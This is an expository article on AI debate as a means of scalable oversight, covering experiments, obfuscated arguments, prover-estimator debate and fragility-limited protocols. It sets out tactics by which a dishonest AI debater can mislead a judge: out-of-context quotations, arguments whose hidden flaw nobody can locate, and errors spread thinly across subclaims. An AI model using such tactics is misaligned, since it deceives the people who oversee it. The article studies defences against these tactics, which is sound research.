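People who hear only one side have little protection against false claims if they do not already know the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure, AI models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead.

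Longer debates rarely helped, which suggests that rebuttal didn't matter much. AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 became clearly less accurate after that. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after two rounds as after one, when neither debater had seen the other's case.

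Rebuttal could still be useful despite these results. The AI debaters often repeated themselves or failed to answer their opponents, and many of these questions depend on a passage that a good debater can quote in the first speech. In the human debates of 2023, stopping after one round contributed to a quarter of the mistakes. Khan and colleagues' human judges also seemed to value the later rounds. None of those who answered the survey said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three.

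### True quotations that mislead

A debater who cannot invent evidence can still mislead with real quotations, which the program would mark as verified. In the debate about the travelling family, the side arguing for money also quoted the grandfather's complaint that "'23 models" were never any good. He meant their vehicle, but the debater presented the remark as disappointment with an investment. A debater can also quote a character who is lying, or leave out the next sentence, where a character takes back what they said.

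The mark that verifies a quotation may even make a misleading argument more convincing, because it confirms the quoted words but not the interpretation, which the judge still has to assess. The judge depends on an opponent to quote the missing context, and this works only if the opponent finds the right passage, has enough space to quote it, and can make the judge see why it matters.

Khan and colleagues read every AI debate in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Better debaters could correct this. In 26%, though, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, for instance because it depended on the story as a whole.

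Debates on other subjects would need other tools. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could run code when they argue about a program, and propose real experiments when they argue about unsettled science. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics, but also note that a model may know things it cannot cite. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, built from many cases. No single case would prove such a judgement right, and the judge could not read them all.

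## Flaws that neither debater can find, and prover-estimator debate

In a halving debate, Bob can pick the right half because he has run the same program as Alice and can see where her results go wrong. In most arguments, he has no results of his own to compare with hers. He may know that her conclusion is false without knowing which supporting claim is wrong, and if Alice doesn't know either, cross-examining her won't reveal it.

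In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can often produce what they called obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. The team at OpenAI had countered earlier tricks by adding rules, but had no rule that worked against this one.

### One false claim in a million

Suppose Alice supports a false answer with two claims, supports each of those with two more, and so on for 20 levels. Her argument rests on 1,048,576 leaf claims, only one of which is false. At each level, Bob chooses which of two claims to dispute. If he has to guess, he must guess right 20 times in a row to reach the false leaf claim, which happens about once in a million debates. In the rest, the judge checks a true claim and Alice wins.

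Checking every leaf claim would expose the flaw, but anyone who could do that would not need a debate. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument, so that Bob can search it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that Alice cannot always do this, because an AI system may reach an answer by a short calculation of its own, while the version a person could check is too long to write out.

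Alice needs no special knowledge to build an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Let F be the false statement that Alice wants to prove, and let A be a statement that both debaters consider 50% likely. Alice claims that A is true, and that if A is true, then F is true. Together, these claims imply F, so one of them must be false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because F is false. Bob therefore has a 50% chance of disputing the false claim. Alice then defends the disputed claim in the same way, with another statement that nobody can settle, and each level halves Bob's chance again.

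Alice can use a similar method in ordinary English. She picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The sub-claim should support her answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, she either ends up defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily defend a false answer.

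### Dividing an error evenly

Barnes and colleagues described a related trick earlier in 2020. Suppose the debaters can count exactly how many numbers in a block of 1,024 have a certain property. For longer stretches they can only estimate, and their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. But both happen to know the exact count for one stretch of about a million numbers, which is 50,000.

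Alice claims the total is 50,008. She estimates 25,300 for the first half and 24,600 for the second, which add up to 49,900, 108 short of her claim. So she adds 54 to each half and claims 25,354 and 24,654. Bob knows her total is 8 too high, which means each half is 4 too high on average. But his estimates are no better than hers, so he can't tell which half is wrong and has to pick one at random. Alice divides that half in the same way, and the average error falls to 2, then to 1, and so on.

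After ten halvings, they reach a block of 1,024 numbers, which they can count. Alice has spread an error of 8 over 1,024 such blocks. If the estimates were fairly accurate, her number for this block is very probably correct, and she wins.

The same difficulty came up in the team's physics debates, in a puzzle about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. Barnes, who was playing both debaters, believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Under Bernoulli's principle, a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, if the height stays the same and no energy is lost. But the dishonest debater could use this principle to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but could not find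 the mistake.

An honest debater could still have told the judge about the perpetual motion machine. The judge would then have had to weigh one large argument against another, which the protocol was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Honest arguments that look the same

A judge who refused to believe any argument that might contain a hidden flaw would also reject true conclusions that depend on long arguments, because a dishonest opponent can always say that one of the steps must be wrong.

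Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Bob honestly says that RSA-2048 is not prime and offers a proof that the test he used is reliable. Alice says that it is prime. She picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which one, he could factor the number. Alice can likewise answer his proof by saying that one of its steps is wrong but she doesn't know which.

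Every step of Bob's proof is correct, and a small part of Alice's argument will almost always be correct too. The judge can tell the two apart only by checking enough steps to have a good chance of finding the rare error in Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate. Bob could probably convince the judge that a flaw in a short proof is easy to find, whereas a factor of a huge number is not. The judge would then count Alice's failure to find a flaw in favour of Bob's proof, but would not count Bob's failure to find a factor in favour of Alice's argument. There was no such easy distinction in the physics questions that Barnes and Christiano had been studying. For every one of them, including the iceberg puzzle, they could build a false argument that seemed indistinguishable from an honest one, and the only evident way to find the flaw was to look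 at every claim.

They also sketched honest arguments for comparison. Writing out less than half of each argument already took about 30 claims. The two sides gave similar probabilities for the leaf claims, and in their largest disagreement one said almost 100% and the other 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf claim to decide for the honest side.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might not fit into a debate. For example, an experienced physicist may sense that an approach will make a problem messy but be unable to justify this to a layperson. The team had not systematically shown its false arguments to other experts, so it is unclear how often they would have spotted the flaws.

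### What hidden flaws do to the theory

The results that put debate in the classes PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only answers in the class MA. For problems in MA, a single system can write a proof of reasonable length, and the judge can check it using random choices. Debate could still save the judge a lot of reading, but it could not establish anything whose full justification is too long for the debaters to search.

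Arguments that can only fail if many of their steps are wrong are an exception. If a false conclusion requires a tenth of the leaf claims to be false, Bob will find a false one about once in ten tries, even if he chooses at random. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is either this robust or short enough to search. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in something they learned from long experience, even when they can't break it down into steps that a layperson could check.

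### The rules of prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives Bob, now called the estimator, an easier job. He only has to say how likely each claim by Alice, the prover, is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

The debate opens with three steps:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no.
2. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
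3. A program draws a yes or a no at random, using Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns a small opening reward.

Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims. An agreed rule determines how their answers settle the claim. For example, the claim may count as true only if all the sub-claims are true.
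3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, and the program uses it to draw a yes or a no. Bob sees each draw before he gives the next probability.
4. The program applies the agreed rule to the drawn answers. The result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns his earlier probability minus the result. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
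5. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round, where Bob's probability for it is the one in dispute.

In the last round, a person answers the remaining question, and this answer replaces the program's result. If the question depends on details of Alice's argument, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies them, so Alice can't adapt them to her advantage. The game is zero-sum, and Alice's reward can be negative.

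The program multiplies the payoffs in step 4 by a stake that grows by a fixed factor each round and reaches 1 in the last round. If the factor is 2 and there are two rounds, the opening reward is 1/4 and the stake in the first round is 1/2.

Alice always chooses where the debate goes next, because she is the one who has to find a mistake. Bob loses nothing by admitting he doesn't know where her error is, as long as his probabilities are reasonable.

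### Why hiding the flaw stops paying

Suppose Alice again claims that a product of two large primes is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose exactly one range does, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Bob has run a primality test, so he says there is no chance the number is prime.

He then says that each of Alice's ten sub-claims has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false, so the program's draws always include one false sub-claim. The result is 0, which matches his earlier probability, and Alice earns nothing.

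Next, Alice has to pick a range and say whether 90% is too high or too low. Suppose this is the last round, so somebody checks the range. If she says "too low", she is right nine times out of ten and earns 0.1 each time. One time in ten, the range contains a factor and she loses 0.9. On average, she earns nothing, and the same is true if she says "too high".

If Bob had to pick the range that contains the factor, as in the earlier protocols, Alice would win nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, she can gain an advantage only if she knows better than Bob where the factor is.

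Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. If a programmer hands in tangled code, a reviewer may be sure that it has bugs without being able to point to one. The reviewer can still put a low probability on the claim that the code works, and a programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are can't show that this estimate is unreasonable. An honest programmer can answer these doubts with enough tests to make the code credible, even if no single test would be convincing.

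Most arguments do not have such tidy probabilities, so the main part of the proof shows that Bob can always find good enough ones. Suppose Alice can predict that Bob's estimates for a certain kind of claim are too low. Bob can have a copy of Alice make the same prediction, then raise his estimates. Each correction brings his estimates closer to the truth, and after a limited number of corrections, Alice can no longer predict his errors.

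This assumes that Bob can use all of Alice's knowledge, which is plausible if both are copies of the same model. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may notice patterns in Bob's errors that he can't correct.

The proof also uses the true answers to choose the corrections. Nobody has the true answers for a hard question, so developers cannot follow the procedure as written. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and does not need vastly more computing power than Alice, but developers would have to find him through ordinary training.

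### The stability condition

The new rules could also let a dishonest Bob defeat an honest Alice by doubting everything she says. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a medicine works and supports this with nine true sub-claims, each about one study. There is one round before the last, and the stakes double each round.

If Bob honestly agrees with her, she earns only the opening reward of 0.25. If he says her claim has no chance of being true, she doesn't get this reward, and she replies that his probability is too low. He can then tell the truth about the nine studies and contradict himself, or doubt them just enough to stay consistent.

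How much doubt Bob needs depends on the rule for combining the studies. If the claim is true whenever most of the studies support it, at least five of the nine must come out false in every draw. At least one true sub-claim then has a probability of 4/9 or less. Alice picks that one, and the judge confirms that it is true. If the claim needs all nine studies, only one has to come out false in each draw. Bob can then give each sub-claim a probability of 8/9, so Alice can never catch him in a large error.

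| What Bob does | Alice earns if most studies are enough | Alice earns if all nine must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the true claim | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Denies it, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Denies it, then doubts the studies just enough | At least 0.56 | 0.11 |

Bob wants Alice to earn as little as possible. His best choice is to be honest if only most of the nine studies must be true, but to lie consistently if all nine must be.

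Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. If Bob's probability for each sub-claim is wrong by at most a small amount ε, the probability of the claim above them must be wrong by at most ρ (rho) times ε. In the example, ρ is 1.8 if it is enough for most of the studies to be true and 9 if all of them must be. Honesty is Bob's best choice only if the stakes grow by a factor of at least ρ each round.

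Increasing the stakes ninefold instead of doubling them would protect Alice in the second case too, but it would make the opening reward, which is all she earns against an honest Bob, tiny. With six rounds before the last, that reward would be less than one part in four million, so the difference between honesty and dishonesty would have almost no effect on training.

The first version of the paper required ρ to be below 1, so errors had to shrink from each level to the one above. Its main theorem contained a mistake. The corrected proofs allow a larger ρ and make the stakes grow by the same factor.

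Scientists already apply a similar standard when they combine the results of many studies. They often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts, one for an honest Alice and one for a dishonest Alice. Here d is the number of rounds before the last.

Completeness means that if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable, she gets at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by being honest. This holds whatever Bob does, even if he has unlimited computing power. With six rounds and a ρ of 2, the minimum is 1/128.

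The soundness part guarantees that if Alice answers only a fraction of questions correctly, Bob can limit her average earnings to about the same fraction of that amount, plus a small margin that he can reduce by doing more work. In the example, an Alice who is right half the time earns at most about 1/256, plus the margin. This holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable and she has hidden the flaws where nobody can find them.

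The gap between honesty and dishonesty is still small, but large enough to use in training. With nine sub-claims per round, six rounds lead to 531,441 possible leaf claims. If only one were false and Bob had to guess which, Alice would lose about once in half a million debates, so training would almost never punish her.

Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, because he has to consider every combination of answers. Nine sub-claims have 512 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. The protocol is practical only if Alice uses a few sub-claims at a time.

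### A guarantee on average

The soundness guarantee covers Alice's average earnings over many questions, not her earnings on each one. Suppose she is right on 90 of 100 similar questions, and neither debater can tell which ten she has wrong. Bob does well by estimating 90% every time, but that estimate is far too high on those ten questions, so a single debate can reward a wrong answer.

This guarantee is acceptable for training, where the average reward shapes the model. If honesty earns more on average, training should produce a model that answers almost all questions correctly. The guarantee is much less useful to someone who wants to check one important answer.

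The order in which the debaters choose their strategies also matters. The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the other player responds to it. Alice leads, because an honest Alice does well against any Bob. The proof builds Bob's estimates around the particular mistakes that Alice can detect, so he has to choose after her. If she changes her strategy, his estimates may no longer work.

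Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. Li and colleagues later designed a protocol for the same class of problems. Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, and the guarantee holds for each question separately.

### When no stable argument exists

Some true answers may have only unstable arguments for them. Suppose Alice argues about whether the largest person alive is a man, starting from an estimate of how often a random man is larger than a random woman. If that estimate is close to 50%, a tiny change in it can reverse the conclusion. Bob can exploit this sensitivity, so Alice may lose even though she is right.

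The soundness guarantee still applies, so instability does not give Alice an incentive to lie. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol returns no answer to such questions, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often. Developers could notice the problem in training, because Alice's average reward would stay below what an honest prover with stable arguments would reach.

An unstable argument can become stable if enough independent evidence supports each of its steps. The debaters replace each question for the human judge with several related questions and take the majority answer. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the idea works for debate, but the amount of evidence needed can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

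The protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. If all nine studies of a medicine rely on the same faulty data, counting them separately makes the argument look robust without making it more reliable. The debate can then reach a false conclusion, so the error affects safety as well as usefulness. The judge would have to establish independence in some other way, perhaps through another debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to do this in general.

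### How much this changes

When the paper came out, Barnes praised its mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She thought the problem had always been to distinguish dishonest obfuscated arguments from honest arguments that look the same. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then some honest debaters lose too. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading.

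She saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may turn out to be rare in practice, either because her recipe does not always work or because most things that debaters know have a short, stable argument. Perhaps the honest debaters in her own experiments should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone may find a protocol for telling whether the debaters would know where any flaw was. For example, an expert can quickly judge the steps of a proof about primality tests, but can't quickly tell which range contains a factor.

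The team behind the protocol had said from the start that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. One member replied that the result should still matter to people who had thought obfuscation not only made honest debaters lose but also let dishonest ones win. The team agreed that experiments were needed and planned more debates between people and new sets of questions for detecting obfuscated arguments, since most earlier experiments had been too limited to reveal the problem.

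Barnes's objection is correct about the theorem. Her honest physics arguments depended on dozens of claims, many of which could undermine the conclusion if wrong, so a dishonest Bob could still defeat them with small doubts. But the protocol does more than ignore suspicious arguments. Its payoffs make it unprofitable to use a hidden flaw, so nobody has to recognise which arguments are suspicious. This is an advantage in training, where a judge can't examine the structure of every argument.

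### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator, using multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, the collection of long texts from the quotation experiments. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. Both roles started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards, with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and checked the final claims by majority vote over several attempts.

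Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every iteration and the prover after every fifth, to imitate the leader-follower order. They scored the estimator by the squared difference between its probability and the truth, where lower is better. An estimator that gives every claim a probability of 50% scores 0.25. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding claims where the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct answers, and penalizing it for moving too far from the original model.

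Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its scores remained erratic. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly differed from the untrained model's. Longer runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave similar results. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The first sub-claim did not properly represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it had access to the text. When sub-claims lose their connection to the original claim in this way, a correct verdict on the last one is almost no evidence about the original answer, so the rewards become nearly random.

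Guan and Hou describe these outcomes as degenerate strategies, in which the models exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into play that conveys no information. They attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, and argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain it. Their results mainly show that the models failed to learn the game. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't present a stable argument or deliberately hide a flaw.

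The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. They suggest first training an estimator on clean, relevant sub-claims, and adding arguments with hidden flaws only once both models can play their roles properly.

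## Making fragile arguments illegal

Prover-estimator debate protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, but nobody checks this during the debate. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that requires stability. An argument is illegal if too few mistakes could overturn it, and Alice loses as soon as Bob shows that hers is illegal.

Bob then picks a sub-claim at random, and the rule guarantees him a reasonable chance of picking a false one. He no longer has to estimate probabilities or find Alice's mistake.

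### The rules

Before the debate, both sides agree on the number of rounds, a limit on fragility, and a rule for combining the answers to sub-claims. Alice then answers the original question with yes or no. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. If the combining rule, applied to her answers, does not give the answer she is defending, she loses.
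2. Bob calculates how fragile her argument is. If the result is above the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using weights from the same calculation. In the next round, Alice has to defend her answer to it.

After the last round, the judge answers the leaf claim. Alice wins if the judge's answer matches hers, and Bob wins otherwise.

Li and colleagues apply this to the AI agent that carries out a social science project. Alice claims that a statistical assumption in the project is justified. Under the agreed rule, the assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. If there are 99 papers, Alice makes one sub-claim about each.

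People must be able to confirm easily that correct answers to the sub-claims would settle the claim above them. If they can't, the protocol rejects the decomposition, even if it is valid, and Alice loses. This would exclude the disconnected sub-claims in Guan and Hou's experiment. But somebody still has to decide whether a majority of papers settles the claim, and the theorems assume that this decision is correct.

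### How many mistakes would change the answer

Suppose Alice answers that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A majority is 50, so if she is wrong about the assumption, at least 17 of those 66 answers are false, and Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false one by picking one at random. If she answers that exactly 50 papers support it, a single false answer could change the result, and his chance may be only 1 in 50.

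The measure of fragility, ρ, is one divided by the chance that Bob can guarantee himself.

| Papers that Alice counts as support | False answers needed to change the result | ρ | Bob's minimum chance if her conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers, because 65 would give a ρ of just over 4.

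Complexity theorists call this measure fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if Alice reversed all of them and left the rest alone. When she counts 66 papers as support, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. The definition gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B and makes the total as large as possible:

ρ = max Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

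The total can be large when an argument has many small blocks, because small blocks need not share sub-claims. Large blocks have to share them, which limits the total. If the weights can only be 0 or 1, the total is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) calls this whole-number version block sensitivity. For the 66 papers it is 3, because they contain at most three separate groups of 17.

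A problem of this kind, called a linear program, has a mirror image with the same solution, called its dual. Here the dual gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ and makes the total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights of the sub-claims in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as packing and hitting. The packing problem maximizes the total weight placed on blocks, and the hitting problem minimizes the weight needed to hit every block. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get none, so the total is 66/17.

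In his lottery, Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight from the dual divided by the total of those weights. He can also use the weights from the first problem to prove that an argument is illegal, because a program can check that they follow the rules and add up to more than the limit.

The weights are not always equal. Suppose a medicine counts as effective if the trial data are genuine and at least two of three analyses show a benefit. Alice says that all four sub-claims are true. The sub-claim about the data has a weight of 1 and each analysis has a weight of 1/2, so ρ is 2.5. Bob picks the data 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, either the data are not genuine or at least two analyses show no benefit, so Bob has at least a 40% chance of picking a false sub-claim. If he picked all four sub-claims equally often, he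 would catch fake data only 25% of the time.

When all n parts of an argument must hold, each part is a sensitive block by itself. Each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is n. But ρ also depends on Alice's answer. If she says the argument fails because one particular part is false, ρ is 1, and Bob always picks that part.

In their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the stability number in prover-estimator debate is the same quantity. This number is easy to calculate for a majority vote, where all the supporting papers play the same role. For an arbitrary rule with 99 sub-claims, a program might have to consider 2⁹⁹ sets of answers, so a practical protocol would need simple combining rules.

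### Why Bob catches a false claim

If Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, at least one of her answers to the sub-claims must also be wrong, because correct answers would lead to the right conclusion. Reversing all of her wrong answers and no others would therefore change the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Neither debater has to know which answers are wrong.

The weights in this block add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob's lottery therefore picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. In the next round she again defends a wrong answer, so the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the probability that she has either broken a rule or reached a leaf claim with a wrong answer is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. If the judge answers that leaf claim correctly, she loses.

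With a limit of 4 and three rounds, Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in one run. Developers can repeat the debate and reject Alice's answer after a single defeat, because an honest Alice with a legal argument never loses. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching a false answer, and about 290 give 99%. With 99 sub-claims for every claim, the full tree has 970,299 leaf claims. If the rules let Alice rely on majorities of 50 to 49 in every round, Bob might catch her only once in 125,000 runs, and 95% confidence would take about 375,000 runs.

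Alice doesn't have to work through the whole tree either. In each run she answers 99 sub-claims per round for three rounds, or 297 in total, and the judge answers one.

Alice gains nothing by hiding a flaw where neither debater can find it, because Bob is not looking for it. Knowing where the flaw is doesn't help her either, because she can't influence the draw. Bob only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, and a simple program could do his job if the rule for combining them is simple enough.

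### When honesty is the best strategy

An honest Alice wins every run, whatever Bob does, if she has a legal argument for the right answer and can answer every sub-claim she raises. Bob can follow the lottery without knowing how Alice plays. Every false answer has the same minimum chance of defeat, whereas the guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This needs qualifying for Bob, who does better to pick a sub-claim he knows is false than to draw one at random. A random draw gives him a minimum chance of winning, which enough runs can raise to near certainty.

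The incentives are worse when the true answer has no legal argument. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice says so and loses at once. If she exaggerates to 66, her conclusion is right but 16 of her answers are false. Bob picks one of these with probability 16/66, and then has to follow the lie down two more levels. Alice could win about 98% of single debates this way. Over 190 runs, her chance of surviving falls to about 5%, but an honest Alice has no chance. Developers could let her decline such questions for a slightly higher reward than she can expect from lying, but the published protocol doesn't include this option.

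### The limit on any better protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. They give the judge every advantage by combining the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker, which sees Alice's whole tree at once. The checker can put m questions to the human-judgement oracle, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers. If every step in the tree has a fragility of at least ρ, and the checker must be right with probability at least 1 − ε whether Alice's conclusion is true or false, then

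m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

With a ρ of 4, three rounds and 95% reliability, the checker must ask at least 58 questions. The protocol needs about 190, so a better one could reduce the number by at most a factor of about three in this case. If all 99 parts of an argument must hold at each of the three levels, the checker must ask at least about 873,000 questions, or 90% of the tree.

For example, suppose a conclusion depends on 99 leaf claims all being true, and a checker examines ten of them. At least one claim has a probability of at most 10/99 of being examined. If that were the only false claim, the checker would usually get the same answers as if every claim were true. The general proof uses the weights on sensitive blocks to find a set of claims that the checker rarely examines, and repeats this at each level of the tree.

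The proof assumes that the leaf questions all differ, since otherwise one answer might settle many of them. It also treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn the answer to a question is to ask a human. But real judgements follow patterns. For example, someone who has found three careless mistakes by the same author has a good idea where to look for a fourth.

The limit applies to the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask. An AI debater would predict most of the answers itself, so the limit mainly concerns the debaters' work. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the questions for the judge to one, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 leaf claims.

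A protocol could do better only by using some knowledge of how people judge, or some other advantage that the proof leaves out. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since he can solve the same problems she can. They doubt that anyone could completely open the black box of human judgement, because that would be like reading its program code.

### Checking without an opponent

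If Bob only does a calculation and a random draw, a second AI system may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They show that one system is enough for some robust computations.

They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers in it are wrong. Their simplest method for such computations has three steps:

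1. The AI system carries out the whole computation and commits to its record of questions and answers by sending a hash, so it cannot change the record later.
2. It uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to a person.

If ε is 1%, the person answers 200 questions, whether the computation contains ten thousand judgements or a million. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most about 14%. Repeating the check lowers that chance.

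Li and colleagues describe this kind of robustness as a special case of low fragility, in which every answer gets the same weight. The two methods suit different tasks. Chen and colleagues' method needs a full description of the computation at the start, and the AI system has to carry out all of it. In the debate protocol, Alice builds the decomposition as she goes and fills in only the branches that Bob picks. Neither team ran experiments, and Chen and colleagues leave open how many realistic tasks are robust enough.

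### Long proofs and flawless contracts

Many valid arguments are fragile in this sense. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes pointed out that its stability condition at the time excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. The current condition is less strict, and a limit of 4 allows a chain of three or four steps.

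But fragility multiplies from one level to the next. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, the longest proof that Alice can defend has 64 steps. If one step is false, Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching it, which is no better than picking a step at random. A debate that repeatedly halves a million-step proof has a ρ of only 2, so it would satisfy the limit in every round, but after 20 rounds Bob's guaranteed chance would be about one in a million. Developers therefore have to limit the depth as well as the fragility of each step. Barnes similarly said that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest.

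A debate protocol can reasonably forbid long chains of argument when every step depends on an uncertain human judgement. If a chain has 100 such steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. A careful reader should doubt the conclusion even if nobody is lying, so the ban excludes little of value.

The same ban makes no sense for exact deductions that a computer can check. If Alice can write a proof in Lean, the whole proof can be a single leaf claim, however many steps it has. People then only have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original question.

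That judgement is still a weak point, because the proof is useless if the statement is wrong. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects most practical computations to have at least one such unstable step. For example, a system may first have to spell out what a question means, and a mistake there could invalidate everything that follows.

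The protocol can tolerate a few indispensable premises, because adding one increases an argument's ρ by only 1. If all 99 papers support a claim, ρ rises from about 2 to about 3, and Bob picks the new premise about a third of the time. AISI also suggests that accidental mistakes in such premises do less harm than deliberate ones, and asks for a proof that a weaker form of stability is enough to prevent those that are deliberate.

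Claims that nothing is wrong are harder to prove under a limit on ρ. If a contract has 1,000 clauses, "this contract has no costly mistake" is true only if every clause is sound, so a direct argument for it has a ρ of 1,000, while "clause 14 contains a costly mistake" has a ρ of 1. Under a limit of 4, Alice can therefore show that the contract is flawed, but she cannot show that it is sound by going through its clauses. Doubly-efficient debate handles this case better, as long as both debaters can read the whole contract.

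### Turning a fragile argument into a robust one

Alice can sometimes replace a fragile argument with a robust one for the same conclusion. Suppose she falsely claims that 91 is prime. She could argue that no number from 2 to 9 divides it, which would prove the claim if it were true. This argument has eight parts and a ρ of 8, and only one part is false, because 91 is 7 times 13.

A different test spreads the error much more widely. It raises a number from 1 to 90 to the 45th power, divides the result by 91 and checks the remainder. If 91 were prime, the remainder would always be 1 or 90. This is a simple case of the Miller–Rabin test, which a number that is not prime passes for at most a quarter of the starting numbers. The debaters can therefore agree that 91 counts as prime if more than half of the 90 starting numbers pass.

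If Alice says all 90 pass, her argument has a ρ of 2. In fact only 18 pass, so Bob catches her 80% of the time with a single draw. For instance, if he draws 2, the remainder is 57.

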